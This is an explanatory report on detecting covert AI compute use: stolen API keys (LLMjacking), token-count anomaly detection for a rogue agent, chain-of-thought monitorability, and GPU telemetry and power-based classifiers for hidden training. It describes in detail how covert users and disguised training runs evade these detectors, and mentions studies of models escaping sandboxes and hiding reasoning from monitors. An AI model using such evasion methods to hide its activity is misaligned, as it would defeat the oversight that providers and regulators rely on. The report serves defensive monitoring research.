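The owner had created the key in 2021 to show a Google map on the shop's website. In late 2025 the owner approved Gemini for a small internal program, which also gave every unrestricted key in the project access to Gemini. According to the owner, Google gave no warning. Anyone who found the key, which had been fairly harmless on a public web page, could now use it to charge expensive AI use to the owner's account.

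Larger organisations can lose money for longer before someone cuts off the access. *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (Duggan, 2026) mentions attackers who used a key stolen from a non-profit that evaluates AI systems to run about $600,000 of inference over three weeks. A large company might not notice that average of about $28,600 a day among its other cloud costs.

Charges were higher in Google's cases, exceeding $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reaching $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access. One reseller made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or at least 17 a second, and passed nearly $1 million in costs to the victim. It could sell unlimited access for about $60 a month because the victim paid for the tokens.

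These real charges are higher than Brucato's worst case from 2024, but they are the most expensive cases, not an average. Duggan points out that Google gives neither the number of incidents nor the total loss. A theft of $50 a month from a large account may go unnoticed and never appear in a published report. The known cases therefore overrepresent thieves who spend a lot quickly.

A bill is also a poor warning because it arrives after the spending. In one of Google's cases, according to Sugue, the intruder watched the provider's billing page to see how much the victim was being charged, and may have known about the losses before the victim did.

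In other thefts, the bill may be almost the only trace. Duggan describes attackers who linked their own cloud projects to victims' billing accounts and ran a model in those projects. A victim who checked only the usage in its own projects would have found nothing unusual.

An accountant who receives the invoice may assume that the engineers are using more AI, and the engineers may never see the invoice. Morin therefore recommends that finance and security staff jointly review unexpected rises in AI spending.

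### Who pays for stolen use?

The account holder normally gets the bill first. Cloud companies use what they call the shared responsibility model, in which the provider protects the service itself and the customer protects its own keys and settings. A stolen key is therefore usually the customer's responsibility.

A Google representative cited this model in an early reply to the Mexican developers, who said the charges could bankrupt them. When Maruccia wrote about the case, Google had not offered to reduce the charges. *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation* describes another case, in which a customer was still disputing charges made with a 2018 key meant for Google Maps. Other developers on the forum argued that old keys should not gain access to expensive models unless their owners ask for it.

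The customers in these disputes had left keys unrestricted, sometimes where strangers could find them, and a provider can't protect a key that its owner has published. But Google decided what an old maps key could do once the project had access to Gemini. Google also had billing records showing that the tyre shop ran up more than 300 times its usual monthly charges in about an hour. Still, if providers always absorbed such losses, customers would have less reason to protect their keys.

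Spending caps would limit the loss for both sides, and Google recommends them. A tyre shop that lost $14,000 would instead have had its AI service cut off for a while if it had set a cap of $100 a month. The maps on its website could have kept working if the cap had applied only to the AI service.

Some of the harm falls on people who never had an account. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told reporters that securing these accounts would also protect others from "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks". If someone uses stolen access to a model to break into another company, that company's losses do not appear on the AI bill, and a refund to the account holder does not cover them.

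### Comparison with illicit mining

Criminals were mining cryptocurrency on other people's cloud accounts before they began stealing AI access, so providers have had more time to build detectors for mining. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a campaign that began on November 2, 2025. The intruders used stolen customer credentials with broad permissions and had miners running within 10 minutes of getting in.

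The attackers created 14 groups of machines, each set to start with 20 and able to grow to 999. That would be 280 machines at the start and nearly 14,000 at the maximum, although the accounts' quotas limited how many could run. Some groups used GPUs and other chips for AI work. The campaign shows that cryptojacking can also expand very quickly, although Google describes it as gradual compared with LLMjacking.

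GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service, detected that the stolen credentials were being used from an unusual network and location, and that the intruders were giving commands that were unusual for the accounts. It then detected the machines contacting internet addresses that AWS already associated with mining. For customers who turn on an extra feature called Runtime Monitoring, GuardDuty can also recognise mining programs on the machines themselves. GuardDuty combined the signals into a single critical alert. AWS's engineers identified the wider campaign by comparing many customers' accounts, which no single victim could have done, and finding similar techniques in them.

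AWS says it alerted customers quickly, but does not give the delay, the number of victims or the cost. The post also advertises GuardDuty, which customers have to turn on. Customers who received an alert still had to delete the machines to stop the mining, and the intruders had made that harder.

Miners are easier to recognise than AI users because most of them have to contact a mining pool, a shared service that hands out work and collects the results. Defenders can list the pools' addresses and block or flag connections to them. They can also look for mining software, since few businesses have a reason to run it on a cloud server. AI models are harder to flag this way because many of the same businesses run them legitimately.

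| Possible signal | Illicit mining on rented machines | Stolen access to a hosted model | Open model server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual sign-in or commands | Yes, if the intruder uses a stolen account | Yes, if someone knows what is normal | No sign-in to check |
| Contact with a suspicious address | Often, when the miner connects to a pool | Only if the thief's own address is known | Only if the visitor's address is known |
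| Suspicious program | Yes, with monitoring on the machine | None, because the provider's own model does the work | None, because the owner's own model does the work |
| Text of the requests | None | Available to the provider, within its retention rules | Available only if the owner records it |
| Higher bill | Yes | Yes | Often none |

The attackers in the November campaign could have used the same credentials and GPUs to run an AI model instead of mining cryptocurrency. AWS could still have noticed the unusual sign-in and the sudden launch of so many machines, and the customer would still have received a large bill. But the machines would not have needed to contact a mining pool, and they could have run the same free software that legitimate customers routinely install.

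## Does longer reasoning make covert use easier to detect?

Longer reasoning often lets a model solve harder problems, but it also generates more tokens for the provider to record. Anyone using a model covertly, whether a thief or an AI agent running without permission, faces a tradeoff between better results and a smaller trace. How strong the tradeoff is depends on the task, the model and how busy the account already is.

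### The cost of a longer answer

The price of a request to a hosted model is the number of tokens times the price per token. Reasoning counts as output, which usually costs more than input:

cost = input price × input tokens + output price × (reasoning tokens + answer tokens)

At $15 per million output tokens, a 1,000-token answer costs 1.5 cents. If the model first produces 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the output costs 31.5 cents, or 21 times as much.

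The computing work follows a similar rule:

compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens + a part that grows with context

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. Many models use only some of them, called the active parameters, for each token. The factor of 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, so a model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 200 billion operations for each token it reads or writes.

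The second part of the formula comes from comparing each new token with the earlier ones. In the standard design, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples this part, so very long reasoning can take more chip time than you would expect from its token count.

Agents also use more tokens because they reread their earlier work. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, and each adds 2,000 tokens to its record. The final record has 200,000 tokens, but if the model rereads the whole record at each step, it reads about 10 million tokens in total. An agent that writes little can therefore have a large token count, even if most of those tokens are cached.

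### What the extra tokens buy

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has measured how results improve as a model gets more tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks. The budgets cover input, reasoning and answers together.

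| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
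| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times the usual one produced almost no gain.

For an agent, longer reasoning mostly means a longer run. The researchers limited reasoning to 16,000 tokens per model call, so the larger budgets mainly allowed more steps and more attempts.

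Long runs also helped on hacking tasks. McFadyen and colleagues analysed results from 71 hacking puzzles, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. All ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. In a longer exercise that simulated a 32-step attack on a network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

An earlier study, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), found much less benefit from larger token budgets. The success rate rose more slowly after about 150,000 tokens, and nearly all successes came within 2.5 million. On one set of hacking tasks, a model that often ran out of tokens gained almost nothing from a larger budget. The two results are compatible if weaker models waste the extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally performed better at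 large budgets, where they solved harder tasks.

The benefit of longer reasoning levels off much sooner within a single answer. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested models on mathematics problems of five difficulty levels. The best reasoning length was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level and 7,500 for the hardest. According to *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), length matters mainly for questions a model sometimes gets right. It makes little difference on easy questions, which the model gets right anyway, or on the hardest, which it nearly always gets wrong.

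Models also often keep reasoning after they have stopped making progress. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) found that, across six open models, an average of 64.3% of reasoning tokens came after accuracy had peaked.

Some studies find that the longest answers are the least accurate. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 93.3% on answers of moderate length but 44.4% on the longest tenth. Qwen3-30B-Thinking had almost no such drop.

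Much of this decline may be due to harder problems rather than longer reasoning. Models finish easy problems quickly, so the longest answers are mostly attempts at hard ones. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) separated the two effects in two small models. Accuracy among unfinished attempts fell after about 2,000 tokens because the models had already finished the easier problems. But between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy on the attempts still under way rose by 8.5 percentage points in one model and 20.0 in the other.

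A covert user can leave a large trace without getting many useful results. On the logic puzzles in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), average token use rose from roughly 4,000–11,000 on the easiest to 20,000–61,000 on the hardest, depending on the model, while GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 5.7%. A provider that only counts tokens would have difficulty distinguishing a failed attempt at a hard problem from a successful one.

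Models also differ in how much their performance improves with extra tokens. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ran two models as agents at low, medium and high reasoning settings. Going from low to high increased output tokens 2.3-fold for GPT-5.4 and 2.6-fold for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's score rose by 23.6 percentage points, almost all of it between medium and high. GPT-5.4's three scores were within 3.7 points of each other, and its best was at medium.

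### A worked example

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) study how outsiders might detect AI systems that operate outside human control. They estimate that a highly active agent could generate 5 million output tokens a day, an average of about 58 a second, which would cost about $75 a day.

The $75 is also about 600 times less than the $46,000 a day that Brucato estimated for a thief using a full quota, mostly because that thief would use far more tokens, 2.88 billion a day. The $75 covers only output, so the agent's full bill would be higher once it included the text the agent reads.

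Even $75 a day would stand out in a small account. The Brazilian tyre shop's monthly bill would have risen from about $44 to more than $2,000. The same increase would be harder to notice in a larger account.

Suppose the agent uses a key stolen from a company. The company's own use averages 20 million output tokens a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of day-to-day variation) of 4 million. The agent's use raises the average to 25 million.

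On a single day, the excess is 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25 standard deviations. If the company's daily use follows a bell curve, use is at least that far above average on about one ordinary day in ten. An alarm set to catch this excess would go off every week or two even without any theft.

Over 14 days, the agent's use totals 70 million tokens. The company's own variation grows more slowly, because busy and quiet days partly cancel out. If the days are independent, the standard deviation of a 14-day total is 4 million × √14, or about 15 million. The agent's use is then about 4.7 standard deviations, and an excess that large would arise by chance in about one 14-day period in 700,000.

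In general, if *e* is the daily excess, *σ* the standard deviation of daily use and *n* the number of days, then

excess in standard deviations = (*e* ÷ *σ*) × √*n*

An alarm set at three standard deviations would catch the agent on only about 4% of days if it checked each day separately, but about 95% of the time if it checked the 14-day total. The 14-day check would also flag about 135 of every 100,000 innocent accounts each fortnight, so the base-rate problem remains.

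A fixed two-week window works best if the theft begins on its first day. The cumulative sum (CUSUM), a method long used in factories and hospitals, avoids this problem. Each day, the detector takes that day's use, subtracts the average and a small allowance, and adds the result to a running total, which it resets to zero whenever the total would become negative. The total keeps returning to zero during ordinary fluctuations but climbs when use stays above normal.

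With an allowance of 2.5 million tokens and an alarm at 20 million, this detector would find the agent after about nine days on average. It would raise a false alarm on each innocent account about once every eight years. Across 100,000 accounts, that is about 35 false alarms a day.

Either method gives the agent time to work. After nine days it has produced 45 million output tokens, and after 14 days it has produced 70 million, which cost $1,050. The models in AISI's hacking tests solved many puzzles within 50 million tokens, a count that includes the text they read. A detector that accumulates evidence could therefore stop an agent that runs for months, but it might notice a single hacking job only after the damage was done.

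### Where the calculation breaks down

The figure of 4.7 depends on each day's use being independent of the others, and a company's daily use usually isn't. A large project may keep use high for weeks, and a holiday may keep it low. If the correlation between one day and the next is 0.5, and it halves with each additional day between them, the 14-day excess drops from 4.7 to about 2.8 standard deviations.

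The provider also has to estimate the company's normal average. With only 28 earlier days of data, that estimate is uncertain, which lowers the excess to about 3.8 standard deviations even if the days are independent. More history would help if the company's use had stayed the same, but the business may have changed since the older data was collected.

The most serious difficulty is that the company's normal use can change. If the company launches a feature that raises its own use by 25%, the provider sees the same 5 million extra tokens a day as it would from covert use. Waiting longer gives stronger evidence that use has risen, but does not show why.

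Real use may not follow a bell curve either. Many companies have mostly quiet days and a few very heavy ones, for instance when they process an archive. The chance of a false alarm is then much higher than the bell curve predicts. A provider can instead measure its detector's false alarm rate by running it on the past records of many legitimate accounts.

The provider can reduce some of these problems by comparing Mondays with Mondays, asking the customer about planned launches, or looking at each project separately. Suppose the company's 20 million tokens come from ten equally busy projects whose use varies independently. Each project then averages 2 million tokens a day, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 million. If the stolen key belongs to one project, the agent's 5 million tokens raise that project's use by nearly four standard deviations on the first day. This is a good reason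 for customers to give each project its own key and check usage by key.

### Which kinds of misuse would stand out?

Researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI argue that cloud providers could, in principle, find some misuse by looking for unusual inference (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026, *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*). They say this could work for tasks that are prone to misuse and also benefit from a great deal of inference scaling, such as using AI to find vulnerabilities in code.

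The hacking results fit both conditions. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) also found that success on hacking tasks rose with the budget and the number of tokens. On a defensive test in which agents investigated security incidents, the model with the highest score used less money and fewer tokens, and runs that spent more did not necessarily do better. In these tests, at least, heavy use helped attackers more than defenders.

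Many other kinds of misuse do not meet the second condition. A person who wants one dangerous instruction or a convincing fraudulent email may need just a short answer, which only a content classifier could catch.

Goemans and colleagues also doubt that the method would work in practice. They are unsure whether misuse requires enough inference to look exceptional to a cloud provider, and whether it will continue to do so. Legitimate users also do the same kind of work. Google's Big Sleep system, for instance, searches code for vulnerabilities so that its owners can fix them. A security company running such a tool all night could look much like an attacker and might use far more compute.

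They see more promise in combining signals. If a classifier finds possibly dangerous content and inference use jumps at the same time, the provider might be justified in inspecting selected logs, provided it can protect privacy. It would have no such reason if the use fitted a verified customer's known purposes. With combined signals, the token count only has to support an existing suspicion.

None of these studies measured the tradeoff directly. The benchmark studies recorded tokens and success but did not include a provider trying to detect the use, and Goemans and colleagues make an argument but report no experiment. A direct test would run the same forbidden task at several reasoning budgets, mix each run into realistic account traffic, and record how often the task succeeded and how often the detector found it.

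The closest result comes from an AISI test of whether monitors can still catch misbehaving models, reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). Models tried to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what a program can do, while a monitor watched their actions. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). This suggests that harder tasks can be harder to hide, but the monitor assessed the agents' actions, not their token use.

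### Growth in ordinary use

Covert use can be detected only if it stands out from ordinary use, which is growing. Bollinger and colleagues cite industry projections that inference would account for about two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026, up from one-third in 2023. They regard the few companies that provide most inference as the best place to look for an uncontrolled agent. But the experts they interviewed warned that the agent's use would be hard to distinguish from legitimate automated traffic.

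Growth in legitimate use makes a fixed excess much slower to detect. If the company in the example grew tenfold and its daily variation grew in proportion, the same 5 million extra tokens a day would be only 0.125 standard deviations. Reaching 4.7 standard deviations would take 1,400 days instead of 14, because the waiting time grows with the square of the variation. No provider could expect the baseline to stay stable for that long.

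Continuous activity is also becoming a weaker warning sign. Requests sent at three every morning would once have looked odd, but many customers now leave agents running overnight.

Fixed spending alerts become less sensitive as token prices fall. If the price per token halves, a covert user can use twice as many tokens before triggering one. Monitoring token counts instead avoids this problem, but lower prices also lead legitimate customers to use more tokens, which raises the baseline for normal use.

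The price of output tokens from strong models has fallen less than one might expect, from $24 per million in Brucato's 2024 example to about $15 in Bollinger and colleagues' 2026 figure, which is for a different model. What a model can do with each token has changed more than the price, since current models are far more capable than those of 2024.

Better models may also need fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues compared successive generations on tasks that each model could solve. Newer models used fewer output tokens on four of six benchmarks, with some of the largest reductions on the hacking puzzles. A detector calibrated to the amount of inference an attack required last year may therefore miss the same attack this year.

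Agents can also become more economical during a task. Bollinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's store for about $1,000. Partway through, it reorganised its work and cut its running costs to a tenth, although the researchers had not asked it to. Its job was authorised, so it had no reason to hide. If the agent in the worked example made the same saving, its 14-day excess would fall from 4.7 standard deviations to about 0.5.

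Some of the tradeoff remains even as models become more efficient, because newer models also solve harder tasks when given large token budgets. Someone who wants a model's best performance therefore still has to use many tokens. The token count is likely to remain most informative for the hardest tasks, while tasks that were hard a year or two ago become hard to distinguish from ordinary use.

Inference scaling can also help a weaker model catch up with a stronger one. Goemans and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3.2, whose weights are free to download, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. If someone ran the model on rented or privately owned chips, the extra tokens would not appear in any provider's token count, but they would still take chip time and electricity.

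### Reasoning without tokens

Late in 2026, researchers reported that models can solve increasingly hard problems without writing out any reasoning. This unwritten reasoning does not appear in a provider's token counts, unlike written reasoning that the provider hides from its customers.

Working this way in AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, 凤凰网 reports. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty.

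Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better after this stage can also do more without written reasoning. Some changes to a model's design have the same effect. OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

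For a provider that counts tokens, the effect depends on how the model avoids writing out its reasoning. If better training lets the model reach the answer directly, it uses less compute. A problem that once took 10,000 reasoning tokens might take none, and the provider couldn't tell from the bill or the chip time how difficult the problem was.

Some designs do part of the work in computation that the token count doesn't reflect. A looped model, for example, passes each token through the same layers several times. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra works this way. If each token made four passes through all the layers, the main part of the compute formula would be four times as large for the same number of tokens. The provider could still measure the chip time, since it runs the model.

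Another approach, latent reasoning, replaces the written steps with a small number of internal numerical states. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, note that this lowers the cost of inference and removes the text that monitors would read. They tested other ways to monitor such models, including examining the internal states. How well these worked depended more on the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written out. A company that runs its own model has that access, but a customer or regulator usually doesn't.

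Better unwritten reasoning should affect long agent tasks less than mathematics problems. An agent that searches a network has to send commands, read the results and decide what to do next, and each exchange adds tokens. Better unwritten reasoning might shorten the thinking between steps or avoid some false starts, but the agent would still have to read what the target system sends back. The hacking tasks that used tens of millions of tokens consisted of many such exchanges, so they would probably still leave a sizeable record.

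When a model does write out long reasoning, the text can help a monitor. AISI instructed models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. A provider that stores and reads long reasoning may therefore learn more from the text than from the token count.

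## Can a provider tell what rented chips are doing without reading customer data?

A company that rents out chips can measure how the chips behave, though it doesn't have the token counts and text that it would have if it hosted the model. Workload classification uses these measurements to infer what kind of computation a chip is doing. Most experiments, like most rules on AI compute, focus on training. Researchers know much less about how to tell one kind of inference from another.

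Many of the measurements are already available. According to *TokenPowerBench* (2025), NVIDIA's management software reports the power draw of each GPU, other standard tools do the same for the server's processors and memory, and power meters give coarser readings for whole racks.

### Why different work leaves different traces

Training repeats three steps. The model makes predictions on a batch of text (the forward pass), then the software calculates how each parameter should change to improve the predictions (the backward pass) and changes the parameters (the optimiser update). The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a token takes about three times as much as reading it, which needs only the forward pass.

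The optimiser update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip draws less power during this step. In a large training run, many chips compute at the same time and then exchange their results. Exchanging results uses less power than computing, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls about once a second.

Inference has two phases. The model first processes all the tokens of a prompt together, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy and raises its power draw to 80–90% of the limit, according to *From Servers to Sites* (2026). It then generates the answer one token at a time, and the chip spends much of that time waiting for data from memory. A busy server handles many requests at once that start and finish at different times, so its power draw usually has no steady rhythm.

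Mining programs repeat one short calculation and don't need to hold a large model in memory. Scientific computing varies more. A simulation may run for days and draw as much power as training, but its memory use and timing usually differ.

A single measurement often cannot distinguish training from other work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested 286 configurations of work other than training, mostly inference. In 35.3% of them, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic was within the range for training. A classifier therefore also has to track how the measurements change over time.

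### Nine readings, once a second

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs already provide: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data traffic into and out of the GPU. Software collects them once a second without measurably slowing the customer's work. The readings contain no prompts, program code or model weights.

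The researchers ran 162 workloads a total of 1,404 times on nine GPU models. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as mining, video rendering and scientific simulation. They cut the records into windows, usually of 30 seconds, and calculated 166 figures for each window, such as its average power and the strength of any repeating cycle.

The classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees. Each tree sorts a window using a series of yes-or-no tests on its figures. The researchers also built a two-stage version. The first stage separates AI work from other work, relying heavily on the levels of memory use and power. The second stage picks out training from the AI work using only patterns over time, so a customer can't pass training off as inference simply by using less power.

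The classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of windows from runs that were not in its training data. It identified 98.9% of training and misclassified 3.06% of other work as training. Five-second windows worked almost as well as 30-second ones. Accuracy on undisguised work stayed above 99% even on a GPU model missing from the classifier's training data.

Even so, with a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, most alarms on a large cloud would be false, because forbidden training would be rare. Training is usually legitimate, so the provider would also need to know which customers had permission to train.

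*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed monitoring methods in April, when workload classification was ready for use with cooperative customers but nobody had systematically tested it on disguised work. In June, Rahman and Tajdari did so over five rounds, inventing disguises to fool the classifier and then retraining it on the disguised runs. Their 20 types of disguise included using the chip less intensively, imitating other programs and mixing training with inference.

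The original classifier, trained only on undisguised work, detected between 6% and 96% of the disguised training in the first round, depending on the type of disguise. After retraining, it detected every type of disguise included in its training data. To test it on new disguises, the researchers left one type at a time out of that data, and it detected an average of 92.2% of the disguised training.

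The classifier did worst against an attacker who knew how it worked. It caught 87% of one type of training disguised by such an attacker, but only 43% of another, which trained a small set of added parameters and hid this among a lot of inference. When the training used several GPUs, the classifier caught at least 99.6% of every type of disguised training, partly because the chips have to exchange data. This is encouraging for detecting large training runs, which need many GPUs, but the tests used at most eight GPUs in a single machine.

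These results depend on the readings being genuine. A cloud customer normally controls its own programs but not the provider's underlying system, so the provider can take the readings itself. A company that owns its chips controls all the software and could send a regulator false readings.

A cloud provider may also have a security reason to switch the readings off. According to *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), researchers showed that an ordinary program could use a GPU's power and temperature readings to identify the type of language model another program was running. NVIDIA responded by recommending that operators disable telemetry on partitioned GPUs and in confidential computing, which uses hardware to hide a customer's data even from the provider. A provider that follows this advice loses the information the classifier needs, unless it can keep the readings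 for itself.

### Measuring power from outside

A physical side channel is a signal a machine gives off as a by-product of its work, such as changes in its power draw. An external sensor can measure these signals without relying on the chip's own software. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 GPU and took about 10 million readings a second.

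The study recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Its classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the drop in power during the optimiser update, a step that inference doesn't have. Accuracy was still about 95% with 1/256 as many readings, so a cheaper sensor might be enough.

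Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four types of disguise, each against a classifier that had seen the other three but not that one. The classifier caught at least 99% of the training for three of the types. It caught only 48–88% for the fourth, which again adjusted few parameters and mixed the training with inference. Adding a check for the brief dip in power raised detection of the fourth type to at least 98%.

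Putting a probe on every GPU in a large data centre would be expensive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studied whether a single meter for the whole facility could detect a large training run. The researchers had no measurements from such a facility, so they simulated its power draw. For training, they used a model based on published measurements. For inference, they built their own model from descriptions of how servers handle requests, and did not check it against real power data.

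Their detector looks for the rise and fall in power that occurs about once a second. Slow chips, heat and network congestion make this rhythm drift, which defeats a test for one fixed frequency. In the simulation, a small drift cut such a test's detection rate from 98% to 59%. The new detector follows the rhythm as it moves. It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames, measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency, and finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

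score = average strength along the path − penalty for changes in frequency

Training produces a strong rhythm whose frequency changes slowly, so it scores highly. Inference may have a strong frequency in one frame, but that frequency is usually different in the next, and the penalty for the change lowers the score. The detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second.

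The 1% false-alarm rate applies to each five-minute window, so one facility would have almost three false alarms a day. For longer observations, the researchers combined the evidence from successive windows and set the rate at 0.1% for the whole run.

The detector can also mistake inference for training. When simulated requests arrived in a regular cycle, related classifiers labelled the inference as training in at least 97% of cases. A customer who processes a large archive in equal batches could produce a similar pattern.

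### What it costs to hide training

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight types of disguise. Only one, which made the amount of work in each training step very uneven, hid most five-minute windows from the detector. Its most effective version hid 73% of windows. This version processed text as fast as normal training, but the model learned less from the text, so a small language model with 30 million parameters needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. Another version hid only 55% of windows and needed 267% more compute.

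The extra cost comes from diminishing returns. A training step that uses more text gives a more reliable estimate of how to improve the model, but doubling the text doesn't double the improvement. The researchers describe this with a standard formula:

progress per step = *B* / (*B* + *N*)

Here *B* is the amount of text in the step, counted in small batches, and *N* measures how much the estimates vary from batch to batch. Progress is a fraction of what a step with unlimited text would achieve. In their experiment, *N* was about 14, so a normal step of 8 batches makes 36% of the maximum progress and a step of 64 batches makes 82%. The larger step uses eight times as much compute for only 2.3 times as much progress. A disguise that mixes very large steps with small ones wastes compute in this way, even if the average step stays the same size.

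A developer who trains openly gets the most learning from the chips but produces a rhythm that the meter can detect. The best disguise tested weakens that rhythm but nearly doubles the compute needed, so a training run that would normally cost $10 million on rented chips would cost about $19 million.

The extra work also gives the provider more time to detect the run. The detector caught 87% of the runs with the best disguise within a day, and all the runs with the other version within six hours. The researchers expected this test never to raise an alarm for 25 of the 200 runs with the best disguise, however long they ran.

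Gargiulo and Kulp found efficiency losses of a similar size on a real GPU. Their disguises reduced training speed by 28–69%, so training on the same amount of text would take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. They slowed the work down rather than making each step less useful.

The cost could be lower for a better disguise or a different model. After Kimpson and colleagues adjusted the training settings, the cost of their best disguise fell from 93% to 81%. Large commercial models have thousands of times as many parameters as the one they tested. Energy storage could also smooth the power before it reached the meter without slowing the training. The researchers did not test this, but they suggest placing the meter between the storage and the chips.

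Unlike the extra compute for longer reasoning, the extra compute for disguise lowers the risk of detection but doesn't improve the result.

### Training split across accounts

A developer could also divide a training run into smaller jobs, each below the size that providers must report. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares this to splitting a large bank transfer into small ones. The jobs may run one after another, each continuing from the last, or in parallel across several accounts or providers.

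Their method starts by marking a job as possible training if its total compute, its speed or the data traffic between its machines exceeds a threshold. They deliberately set these thresholds low. For a legal limit of 10²⁶ operations, they suggest examining any job above 10²⁴. A developer who kept every job below that level would need more than 100 jobs to reach the legal limit.

The method then adds up each customer's possible training jobs, including jobs that ran one after another, and parallel jobs if they exchanged a lot of data. If the combined compute or speed is too high, an inspector examines the customer's work. Seferis and Fist expect that secret training would still be possible, but they want to make it so slow that a developer who stays below the limits would need at least three years to train a leading model.

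Data traffic matters because parallel training jobs normally have to exchange model updates. For a model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, one full exchange is about 200 gigabytes. Newer methods of decentralised training cut communication about 500-fold in experiments with small models, mainly by exchanging updates less often. Seferis and Fist argue that this would still leave large, regular transfers for the provider to notice. They acknowledge that their method would fail if the parallel jobs could run almost independently.

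The proposal rests on stated assumptions rather than tests on real cloud records. It also requires providers to know which accounts belong to the same customer and to share information about large jobs with one another or with a central body.

The method would work poorly for inference, which is much easier to split than training. A covert user could spread many separate questions over accounts at several providers, and no traffic would link the machines because they wouldn't need to exchange data.

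### Can it recognise unusual inference?

None of these experiments tested whether a provider can tell ordinary inference from inference that is unusual for the customer. Rahman and Tajdari put all language-model inference in one category and did not test a server that handles many users at once. In Gargiulo and Kulp's inference samples, the models only read prompts and did not write answers, so the study does not show how lengthy reasoning affects power.

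The power use of ordinary inference varies widely. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) shows that the timing of requests, the type of task, the software settings and the hardware all change how much power a server uses. In one example, power per GPU fell from 551 to 439 watts when the same model ran on four GPUs instead of one. A customer who changed only this setting could look different to the provider.

Longer reasoning affects power use, but so do other factors. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) compared coding agents, mathematical reasoning and continuous serving, and found that energy use depended on the number of output tokens, the growth of the text the model has to reread, how requests were grouped and the chip's power limit. On a busy server, total power mainly follows the number of active requests, so one long answer may look much like several short ones.

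An observer can sometimes estimate the length of an answer if the chip handles only one request at a time. *PAGE404* (2026) describes an experiment with a small model in which timing signals revealed when it finished reading the prompt and when it finished writing. The experiment used 20 prompts and assumed that the observer already knew which model was running. A commercial server that mixes many requests would be much harder to measure this way.

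Other methods identify the model but not what the customer uses it for. WAVE, a system that Rahman and Tajdari compare with their own, distinguishes families of inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy. It reads detailed performance counters, which makes the work take 13 to 54 times as long, so no provider could monitor all its customers this way. Identifying a model does not always require measurements that slow the work this much, since the attack that prompted NVIDIA's advice needed only power and temperature readings.

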